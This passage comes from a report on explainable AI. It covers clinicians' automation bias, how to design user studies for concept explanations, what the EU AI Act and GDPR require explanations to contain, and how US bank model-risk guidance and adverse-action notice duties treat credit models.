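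Bogani and colleagues also recorded how often people corrected the model's concepts, a fairly direct test of the claim that a user "immediately knows" when a concept is wrong. Participants corrected 22% of the wrong concepts in the emails and 33% in the sparrow pictures, and about a third of the people who could change the concepts never did so. Some may have noticed a mistake without fixing it, and specialists would presumably do better in their own field, but the claim still looks optimistic.

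### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and ignore, or not look for, evidence against it. It tends to be worse when people are short of time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, also links over-reliance to explanations that users find highly reassuring.

A plausible concept name could easily reassure a dermatologist. Chanda and colleagues warned in 2024 that a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the area highlighted by a heat map will assume that the model used it. Naming the feature removes that guesswork, but it also gives her a medical argument for the diagnosis. If the screen shows "ragged border", she will probably examine the border, and many harmless moles have slightly uneven borders. She may then think she has checked the diagnosis, although she has checked only one of the reasons for it.

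Few researchers have measured this danger directly. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it and improved decisions in 23 of 34. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found a benefit, two found harm, and the other two found mixed results or no effect. In one of the negative studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the outputs that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

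The review concludes that explanations based on concepts or examples look more promising than heat maps, but the evidence for concepts is thin. Six of the reviewed studies explicitly tested safety, and none of them is among the five that the review lists under TCAV or concept bottleneck models. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated most of the studies at high risk of bias.

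Both studies with good safety results used explanations designed to counter automation bias, one by adding friction to the decision and the other by presenting contrasting arguments. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes similar evidence for "cognitive forcing", features that make users stop and think. For example, a skin classifier could require the dermatologist to enter her diagnosis before it displays its own. This step would take a few seconds per patient, and a manufacturer could add it to any kind of explanation.

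### What intensive-care staff asked for

*The EU AI Act, Stakeholder Needs, and Explainable AI* (Hummel, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for hospitals whose intensive-care beds are full. It uses the past 24 hours of readings, such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, to predict how much longer each patient will need to stay. It doesn't recommend whom to move. Experienced coordinators make that choice partly by intuition, so the system could be most useful to junior doctors.

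The team held a workshop, interviewed clinicians and followed one on a ward round to find out what they needed. The clinicians wanted to be able to question a prediction, especially when it conflicted with their own judgement. The most dangerous mistake would be to predict a short stay for a patient who is still very ill. The team concluded that explanations should be "comprehensible, plausible, and correct", but these aims can conflict, because a correct explanation should look implausible when the model is badly wrong.

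Hummel and colleagues illustrate a display that uses SHAP to show the five most influential measurements, hour by hour, and whether each lengthened or shortened the predicted stay. A doctor could notice that a short prediction depended on a heart rate reading she knows to be faulty, but she could not learn from the display that the model had no information about, say, a new infection. Hummel and colleagues explain how they chose this display but don't test whether it helps doctors catch the dangerous mistake.

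Clinicians in another project also wanted to compare what the AI had detected with what they had observed. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows the project's developers, who first showed clinicians risk predictions without any explanation, to see what they would ask. The developers had expected requests for technical accounts of the model. Since the clinicians wanted this comparison instead, the developers considered showing them which parts of a patient's video had raised the risk score. A relevance map for a skin classifier could serve the same purpose if it marked where on the photograph the model had found a ragged border.

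### Loan officers and applicants

Results from clinics may not carry over to banks. A loan officer can check "recent missed payments" against the account record, which is easier than deciding whether a lesion's border is ragged. Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when users can identify them objectively. But a bank rarely finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so loan officers get little feedback on mistaken refusals.

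Experiments with lay people suggest that explanations could help consumers. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, asked 4,302 people recruited online to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. A refused loan applicant has a different task, because she must recognise a mistake about herself. She may do this better than a loan officer if the explanation mentions a payment she knows she made, but she is no better placed to know whether the model weighed that payment sensibly.

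### What a manufacturer could show in a user study

A regulator could ask the manufacturer to randomly assign intended users to see either the model's output alone or the output with the explanation. The cases should include wrong outputs, some caused by spurious concepts from the inventory. For the skin classifier, these could be melanomas that the model misses because of a plaster. The manufacturer would report users' trust and confidence separately, not as evidence that users can detect errors.

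The main results would be the shares of wrong and correct outputs that users reject. Both are necessary, since a dermatologist who rejected everything would catch every mistake. Suppose the model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and an explanation raises error detection from 50% to 65%. Users then catch 1.5 more mistakes on average, but if they also reject an extra 2% of the 90 correct outputs, they introduce 1.8 new ones. This might still be worthwhile if the extra mistakes they catch are missed melanomas and the new ones are unnecessary biopsies.

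A third group could see false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test, in which researchers shuffled the reasons given for insulin doses without telling the doctors. If users do equally well with real and shuffled explanations, the content of the explanations isn't helping them.

The manufacturer should calculate the sample size before starting. To detect a rise in error detection from p₁ = 0.50 to p₂ = 0.65, the usual formula for each group is:

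n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. The result is:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 167

If each clinician judges one wrong output, the study needs 334 clinicians, 167 per group. The reader study in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* had six ophthalmologists, some of whom were also authors, and no formal sample size calculation.

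Each clinician can judge several wrong outputs, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so ten answers from one clinician provide less information than one answer from each of ten. If each clinician judges m wrong outputs, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgements, where ρ measures this resemblance from 0 to 1. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.2, it needs 2.8 times as many, or 468 per group. That takes 47 clinicians per group, or 94 in total. The manufacturer would have to estimate ρ from a pilot study and use varied cases, because ten photographs of the same kind of plaster would reveal little about other errors.

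Many manufacturers can afford a study of this size, though a small company might struggle to recruit 94 dermatologists. If the explanation fails the test, the manufacturer could remove it from the clinician's screen and still give the concept inventory to an assessor. An assessor has more time than a doctor with a patient waiting, and can order an artefact test instead of relying on a glance at the map.

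## What the EU AI Act requires a provider and a deployer to explain

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to document it for the authorities, write instructions for deployers and make human oversight possible. Deployers of some systems must explain individual decisions to the people affected. A hospital that buys the skin classifier is a deployer, while a bank that develops its own credit model is both provider and deployer. The Act does not prescribe concept inventories, relevance maps or any other explanation method.

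These duties are separate from the Article 50 "transparency obligations" that began in August 2026. According to the European Commission, those obligations include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and marking generated content.

### Who owes an explanation, and from when

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems but did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86 or Annex IV.

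| Duty | Who explains to whom | Bank's credit model | Skin classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider to authorities and notified bodies | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider to deployer | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider to the deployer's staff | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
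| Individual decisions (Article 86) | Deployer to affected person | 2 August 2026, but open to dispute | Does not apply |

The credit model has the earlier date because it is a stand-alone system covered by Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a note from the leasing industry's European federation, confirms that the list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud. The skin classifier is high-risk because EU product law already requires an outside assessment of it.

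The start date of Article 86 is open to dispute. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that duties the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates, and Article 86 is outside the postponed sections. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is postponed until December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that it does not yet use a high-risk system.

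The amended Act applies to a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 could run it for years without having to provide any of these explanations. It is unclear whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change of design.

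### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents. The most relevant item covers the system's "general logic", the main design decisions and the reasons for them, the goal of training, and "the relevance of the different parameters".

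"Parameters" makes more sense if it means the factors that the system considers, such as income and outstanding debt, which is how a lawyer might read it. To an engineer, a neural network's parameters include the weights of its connections, often millions of them, and nobody could usefully describe the relevance of each. A bank could satisfy the lawyer's reading by ranking its input columns. The skin classifier's inputs are pixels, so ranking them would be meaningless. A concept inventory, with the relevance of each concept pooled over many photographs, would be a much better answer.

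The provider probably doesn't have to give that answer. Annex IV places the general logic and the parameters under "design specifications", which a provider could read as covering what its engineers designed and not what the network learned. Sovrano, Lognoul and Vilone studied the Act alongside data protection and device law in *Aligning XAI with EU Regulations for Smart Biomedical Devices*. They consider explanation tools crucial for compliance but acknowledge that nothing explicitly requires their use.

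A concept inventory would also help with two other items in the file. The provider must describe foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk, including discrimination, so a "ruler" unit or a concept close to "lives in a poor district" belongs there. The provider must also include test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and these could cover ablations and artefact tests. A provider that never looks for spurious concepts will have fewer risks to report, but an authority could reply that rulers in skin photographs are a well-known problem and therefore foreseeable.

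Under the amendment, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can now obtain documentation in accessible language through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. An equality body would learn more from a concept such as "lives in a poor district" than from a diagram of network layers.

Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. The maker of a skin classifier could easily be a small company, so it matters whether the form keeps the question about relevance.

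### Instructions for use

*Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and requires their instructions for use to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) highlights two items that the instructions must contain "where applicable": the system characteristics relevant to explaining its output, and the information deployers need to interpret that output.

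The provider could satisfy much of this without describing how the model works internally. A dermatologist can interpret a melanoma score fairly well if she knows how often lesions with that score turn out to be cancer and for which patients the system performs poorly. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, describes explainability techniques as one way to help a provider comply.

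An inventory of 512 units would be complete but not concise. The provider could instead list the main concepts and any artefacts that still affect diagnoses, and keep the full inventory in the technical file. For example, the instructions might tell clinicians to remove plasters before taking a photograph, because the system is more likely to classify a lesion as harmless when a plaster is visible. Clinicians can follow that advice without understanding relevance maps.

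For an authority that cares about faithfulness, "correct" may be the most useful word in the article. If the instructions tell users that the map shows why the system reached its diagnosis, and ablations show otherwise, the instructions are incorrect. The provider would have to test the map or describe it more modestly.

### Human oversight

Article 14 concerns the people whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the system must, among other things, enable them to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its outputs correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Their oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

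Article 14 adds that overseers should interpret the output "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The words "for example" make it hard to argue that such a tool is compulsory, but "available" gives an authority some grounds to question a provider that doesn't supply one. If a competitor's skin classifier comes with a tested relevance map, the authority could reasonably ask why the provider's own has none.

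A relevance map alone is weak evidence of compliance, because the trials in the previous section gave little sign that explanations reliably help professionals reject wrong outputs. A provider that relies on a map to satisfy Article 14 should also include a user study that measures how well users detect errors.

The concept inventory may help more with oversight than the map does. A hospital that knows which artefacts mislead the classifier can train its staff to look for them, and can send any photograph that contains one to a second dermatologist.

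### The affected person's right

Of these duties, only the one in Article 86 falls on the deployer. It applies when a deployer bases a decision about a person on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's page on the article, she can obtain an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the "main elements of the decision taken".

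A patient has no such right over the skin classifier's diagnosis, because the classifier is high-risk under product law rather than Annex III. The gap is surprising because a missed melanoma can do far more harm than a refused loan.

The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, but Recital 171, which helps interpret it, refers to decisions "based mainly upon" that output. A bank whose loan officers also consider several other documents could use the recital to argue that the right does not apply. The recital also helps applicants, since it states that the explanation should give them a basis for exercising their rights. An applicant told only that "an automated score contributed to the decision" has very little to dispute.

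Article 86 does not require the bank to describe the model's components. A relevance map could supply some of the main elements, such as "recent missed payments", if the bank adds the account entries behind them. It could not show the system's role in the decision, because it does not indicate whether a loan officer could overrule the score or ever does. BEUC wants applicants to receive more, including the specific data used and an account of how the system arrived at the outcome. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs, guides businesses through answering requests for an explanation.

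A bank that buys its credit model may be unable to produce a relevance map, because making one requires access to the network. Article 86 puts no duty on the supplier, so the bank has to rely on what the supplier provides under Article 13. The bank would be wise to include relevance maps, and the tests behind them, in the purchase contract.

### What data protection law already requires

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which concerned the woman refused a phone contract that would have cost about €10 a month.

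The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce her credit profile. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. But the court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

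"Actually applied" comes close to requiring a faithful explanation, since one that misstates how the model used her data would not describe the procedure applied to her. A bank does not have to disclose a concept inventory. A relevance map would be a reasonable starting point if ablations supported it and the bank put it into plain language.

The court's suggestion about different data amounts to a counterfactual. A counterfactual is easy to understand, but Günther and colleagues prove that a true one may reveal almost nothing about how a complicated model treats any other application.

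The ruling also limits trade secrets as a defence. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

A bank can't necessarily avoid the GDPR by having a loan officer sign the refusal. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Because it is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply, an applicant refused in late 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR.

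### Overlapping laws and missing standards

The European Commission may reduce the provider's duties for the skin classifier before they begin. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under powers in the AI Act, to limit the AI Act's overlap with product law. The European Union's amendment allows these rules to restrict specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include those on technical documentation, instructions for use and human oversight. The rules must name the products and requirements concerned, and the European Parliament or the Council can block them.

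A restriction is possible only where product law protects people at least as well as the Act and the overall level of protection does not fall. Device makers could point to the instructions for use they already have to write, but the device rules don't mention explainability, so the makers would struggle to show that those rules fully replace the duty to make outputs interpretable. The mechanism does not affect the bank's credit model, because no product law makes it high-risk. The Commission's separate proposal to move medical devices to another part of the Act's product list would go much further.

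As of October 2026, providers also had no harmonised standard on transparency. The amendment requires the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the Act and product law together. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. These guidelines could explain what "interpret a system's output" means in practice.

Until a standard exists, Annex IV requires the provider to describe its own solutions in detail. A provider could therefore propose label accuracy, ablation and coverage as its tests, and choose its own pass marks. However, it would not be presumed to comply, and the authority might later disagree with its choices.

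In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) found that this uncertainty already worried people in the field. They contacted 50 candidates and interviewed the eight who agreed, all of whom were based in Europe and had at least five years' experience. Interviewees complained that the Act doesn't specify what counts as transparent or interpretable. Some expected companies to adopt "superficial explanations just to meet regulations", and one thought that common tools such as SHAP were too technical for most users.

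Eight volunteers can't show how common these problems are, and three of them, a sales executive and two research scientists, were not compliance specialists. Still, the fear of superficial explanations is plausible, because an untested heat map is easy to produce and authorities have no agreed test for rejecting one. Several interviewees recommended regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test their approach with an authority before launch. Under the amended Act, every member state must have one running by 2 August 2027.

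### Scoring methods against the Act

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) scores ten explanation methods that work with any kind of model, including SHAP and LIME, to help providers choose one.

A lawyer on the team first translated the articles into properties that an explanation should have. Under this reading, an Article 86 explanation must be faithful, stable and short, but need not be complete, while Annex IV requires a complete and detailed account of any length. The Act mentions few of these properties, so another lawyer might draw up a different list.

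The team then rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers reviewed them against the literature and changed every one. To calculate a score, they divided each rating by 5 and averaged the results within three groups of properties (faithfulness, robustness and complexity):

group score = Σ λ(s) × rating(s) / Σ λ(s)

Here λ(s) is 1 if the law requires property s, 0.75 if the property is only preferable and 0.5 if the law requires it in part. The final score is the average of the scores for the groups that apply. For Article 86, SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, so its final score is 0.80. SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for Article 11 and Annex IV, with 0.76.

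The averaging hides serious failures. Anchors, a method that explains an output with a short if-then rule, came second for Article 86 with a score of 0.68. Its stability rating was 1 out of 5, the lowest possible, although stability is mandatory in the study. Its rules are very short, so it got a perfect score for complexity, which offset the stability rating in the average. A court is unlikely to accept an unreliable explanation just because it is short.

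The ratings are also judgements about methods in general, not measurements on a particular model. SHAP received full marks for avoiding irrelevant and missing factors, but it can be uninformative when a model is complex. Sovrano and colleagues checked that moderate changes to the legal weights did not alter the ranking, but they did not report a similar check on the ratings, which are more doubtful. They state that the scores do not prove compliance. A provider could use the scores to shortlist methods but would still have to test the chosen method on its own model.

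The study does not score any concept-based method, but its criteria for including methods are helpful. For Annex IV, it considers only methods that describe the whole model before use, and for Article 86, only methods that explain a particular output after the event. A concept inventory would meet the Annex IV criterion, and a relevance map would meet the Article 86 criterion. Articles 13 and 14 require both kinds of information.

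### Stating what an explanation does not show

Even a faithful explanation can mislead a person who reads too much into it. Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach an Explanation Card stating what readers can and cannot conclude from the explanation, so readers don't need to know its limits already.

They imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account and is refused a loan. The bank tells her to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is older and earns more, and that saving more than $14,000 can't hurt. The bank has promised neither, and if it uses a complicated model, it could refuse her again.

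A card would give the limits within which the advice holds. If f is the model's score, t the approval threshold and x_C the application that the bank suggests, the provider looks for lower limits l and upper limits u around x_C such that

f(x) ≥ t for every application x with l < x < u.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a region is informative, and that one with neither this region nor a similar one around the original application is not. A region may be too small to be useful in practice, so the card has to state its size.

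The sample card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit records, with amounts in Deutschmarks. It advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and build up 100 DM. The advice holds for any larger sum, as long as she does not open a checking account. Changes to her housing or other loans would not affect the advice, but a new job or another dependant might. The warning about the checking account is especially useful, because someone opening a savings account could easily open a checking account too.

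A provider can read these limits directly from a decision tree's rules. For a neural network, the provider would usually have to estimate them by testing many altered applications, and the card should make that clear.

A second card helps doctors interpret SHAP scores from a model that predicts heart disease. Older patients may have higher SHAP scores for age, which suggests that the predicted risk rises as a patient gets older. In one example, however, the predicted risk falls when only the patient's age increases, because age also affects the scores of other features. The card shows how much the prediction can vary among similar patients. When the range is wide, the doctor has reason not to conclude from the SHAP scores that risk rises with age.

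Günther and colleagues believe that cards could help providers comply with Article 13 and help deployers prepare explanations under Article 86. They leave user studies to future work, so nobody yet knows whether applicants or doctors would read or understand the cards.

A card for a concept relevance map would have to prevent different mistakes. A dermatologist might assume that a named concept is present in the lesion, or that the named concepts explain the whole score. The sketch below uses the earlier invented photograph, with a melanoma score of 3 and 50% coverage, and its other figures are also invented.

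| Part of the card | Text for the dermatologist |
|---|---|
| Result | The melanoma score is 3. The system reports melanoma from a score of 2. |
| Main concepts | "Blue-white veil" contributed 2 and "ruler" 0.5. |
| Unnamed concepts | Half of the relevance in this photograph belongs to concepts without a name. |
| Ablation and editing | Switching off the "blue-white veil" unit lowers the score to 1.7, which changes the result. Editing out the ruler lowers it to 2.6, which does not. |
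| Label accuracy | In tests, 75% of the photographs that strongly activated the "blue-white veil" unit showed a veil. |
| Stability | The same two named concepts ranked highest in 47 of 50 slightly altered copies. |
| You can conclude | The result depends on the unit labelled "blue-white veil". The ruler did not decide it. |
| You cannot conclude | That the lesion has a blue-white veil, that the diagnosis is correct, or that another lesion with a veil would get the same result. |

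The provider would measure label accuracy once for each unit. Software could fill in the other rows from a template, although the ablation, editing and stability rows require extra runs of the model for every photograph. A busy dermatologist might see only the result and the last two rows, with the others one click away. If editing out the ruler did change the result, the software should prompt her to take a new photograph without it.

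## Bank model risk guidance and reasons for refusing credit

American supervisors ask banks to manage the risk that their credit models are wrong. The supervisors' guidance covers the whole model but isn't binding. Credit law requires lenders to tell refused applicants why, but a few lines in a letter are enough to comply.

### What the 2026 guidance lets a supervisor ask

For 15 years, US banks checked their models against SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve developed with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. According to the American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, regulators meant the old guidance to stop banks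 from using bad models, while in the new guidance they also recognise the risk of not using models.

The Federal Reserve expects SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may also find it relevant. The guidance applies to complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a fixed list of lending rules. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI (systems that produce content or carry out tasks on their own) because they consider these too new and fast-changing.

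SR 26-2 accepts either interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models as evidence that a network is conceptually sound. Benchmarking reveals much less, because it can show that a network predicts defaults better than an ordinary scorecard but not why. Two models trained on the same records may also rely on the same spurious concept, so comparing them may not expose it.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, also withdrew the agency's examiners' booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The booklet was more explicit about explainability than SR 26-2. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, when a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the booklet called for a judgement on whether the model's explainability was appropriate to its use. It also told examiners to check whether the bank's risk ratings took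 explainability into account. SR 26-2 contains no equivalent test.

An examiner can still ask most of the useful questions, including who challenged the model's design, whether they had the expertise, independence and authority to change it, what evidence the developers produced, and what limitations the validators found. If the bank relies on a relevance map, she can ask whether ablations support it. But she can't criticise the bank merely for having no concept inventory, because departing from the guidance is not in itself grounds for criticism.

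The exception for unsafe practices and violations of law gives the examiner more power, though often only after something has gone wrong. Suppose a bank's network learned from a period when lenders let borrowers postpone payments, and it treats them as a clean record. If the bank lends heavily on that basis and suffers serious losses, the examiner could call its model management unsafe or unsound. If the bank sends refused applicants the wrong reasons, she could cite a violation of credit law. In either case, she could use the missing inventory as part of the evidence, but it would not be an offence in itself.

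A bank that buys its model would also need the supplier's help to build a concept inventory. SR 26-2 accepts that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methodology, but still treats understanding the model's conceptual soundness as sound practice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by British regulators in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

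In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" means AI, a usage the agency took from a presidential order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the framework covers credit decisions and AI agents. A bank may consider explainability when it classifies the risk of a particular use, along with factors such as the effect on customers and whether a decision can be reversed, but the framework sets no expectations for banks.

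Even so, the guidance may have some influence. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that banks typically follow such documents closely. According to *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026), the advocacy group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

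The agencies may ask for more. In April they announced plans for a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, which could lead to new guidance. The exclusion of generative AI will also matter more if lenders start using it to decide on loans. According to an OCC report quoted in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, banks "may consider expanding" generative and agentic AI to material financial decisions. The report also lists lack of explainability among the challenges.

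### Firmer expectations elsewhere

Several other authorities expect more, at least formally. The table draws on Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' September 2025 review, and the table's last column suggests how a bank could use concept-level evidence.

| Authority | What it expects | Possible use of concept-level evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Prudential Regulation Authority | Banks count poor explainability towards a model's complexity, and tell users about its merits and limitations | Coverage could inform the complexity rating |
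| Canada: OSFI | Validators ensure that relevant stakeholders can understand the model (2023 draft) | An inventory in plain language for staff who are not engineers |
| Euro area: European Central Bank | Models used to calculate capital meet international banking standards | Evidence of what drives the estimated risk of default |
| Singapore: Monetary Authority | Customers can ask about an AI-driven decision, appeal against it and request a review | A relevance map for the disputed decision |
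| United Arab Emirates: central bank | Banks treat a supplier's model as unfit for purpose if they don't fully understand it | An inventory obtained from the supplier |

The Canadian entry comes from a consultation draft. OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, published the final guideline in September 2025, which takes effect in May 2027.

The Emirati standard is the strictest of these. Read literally, it would exclude almost any neural network from a supplier, because an inventory normally leaves some units unlabeled. Japan's regulator takes nearly the opposite view, accepting that a bank may have to validate a supplier's model using the best information available.

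Under European capital rules, a bank that uses its own models to calculate capital must show that the results are "plausible and intuitive". Dutch regulators, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, point out that an AI model can produce counterintuitive results that are better estimates. A bank could also satisfy a demand for intuitive results with a relevance map that looks sensible but is unfaithful to the model.

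The Swiss regulator, FINMA, has a more useful approach. Where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors or auditors, FINMA looked more closely at whether its AI application could be explained, including what drove the results and how the application behaved under different conditions. A bank could provide an inventory of what drives its model's results, and show how the model behaves by editing credit applications and recording how the score changes.

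The European rules on high-risk systems also cover creditworthiness models and give refused applicants a right to an explanation, as the previous section described. Singapore's approach similarly gives customers a way to challenge a decision. A supervisor who reads a validation report may never learn that an entry on one person's record belongs to someone else.

### The argument for trading explanation against safeguards

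In a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry that strict explainability rules could keep better models out of banks. They argue that nobody can conclusively attribute a deep neural network's output to combinations of inputs, because the network may have thousands of parameters that interact in complicated ways. A supervisor who required a full account of how the model reached each result would therefore have to reject any such network.

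They also find it ironic that, under rules that scale with risk, supervisors demand explanations most firmly for the models that are hardest to explain. A model that is hard to explain gets a higher risk rating, and a higher rating brings stricter requirements.

As a first step, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for instance by comparing the two in various scenarios. A more consequential step would be a waiver allowing a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if its performance were "unambiguously and significantly better" than a simpler model's. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and a mechanism that automatically halts the model in extreme conditions.

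For models that calculate a bank's required capital, they propose restricting complex models to certain kinds of lending or applying a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. Suppose the standard method gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its minimum capital, while its own model gives €60 billion. Under the 72.5% floor in Basel III, the international capital rules, the bank must use €72.5 billion. If supervisors set an 85% floor for models that are hard to explain, that figure would rise to €85 billion.

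The capital floor is a sensible safeguard because it works even if nobody understands the model. If the network underestimates risk for a reason that no explanation reveals, the bank still holds a reasonable amount of capital. But the floor doesn't help refused applicants, because a bank with ample capital could still refuse people because of a concept close to "lives in a poor district".

Clinicians in earlier trials often accepted wrong outputs, so human oversight is too weak a safeguard to support the argument. Stability tests are also limited, because a model that consistently relies on a spurious concept can still pass them.

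The main objection is that trading explainability for accuracy may be unnecessary. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, take a different view, that complex models don't always predict better than interpretable ones. Rudin argues much the same about data with meaningful columns, the kind lenders have. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors advises insurers to consider simpler models when the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations.

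Whether a complex model is better is partly an empirical question, but it is hard to answer with lending data. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications and approves 7,000. It will learn who repays among the 7,000, but not whether the other 3,000 would have repaid. A new network may look better because it is ranking people the old model already approved, and the bank can't easily check whether its predictions would be more accurate for the refused applicants.

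The first step, comparing a network with a readable model, therefore seems much easier to defend than the waiver. It takes little work, and if the readable model does equally well, the bank doesn't need a waiver. A waiver would also be limited in the United States, where supervisors can relax their own guidance but can't excuse a lender from a statutory duty to explain a refusal.

### The duty to give specific reasons

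That duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explains how the Act applies to complex algorithms. The bureau has since withdrawn the circular, but the provisions it quotes come from the Act, its implementing regulation (Regulation B), and the bureau's official interpretations of that regulation.

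A lender that refuses credit, cuts off an account or makes its terms worse must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Telling an applicant that she "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It also can't tick the nearest item on a sample form if it didn't use that item in its decision.

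This is close to a legal requirement for faithfulness. The CFPB pointed out in a note to the circular that after-the-fact methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations.

The lender also doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If "age of automobile" was a reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. A lender can therefore comply without showing that the factor was sensible to use, and an applicant may receive an accurate notice that cites a spurious concept.

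Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score must disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. Disclosing these factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because the reasons for the score may not be the reasons for the refusal. A bank whose own network combines a purchased score with income and employment data would have to explain how its network used all three.

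### What remains after the CFPB withdrew its circulars

The 2022 circular's most forceful point was that lenders can't defend themselves by saying they don't understand their own models. If a model is so complex that the lender can't give accurate reasons for refusing credit, the lender may not use it. A second circular, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), covered lenders that use AI or complex models together with the bureau's sample forms.

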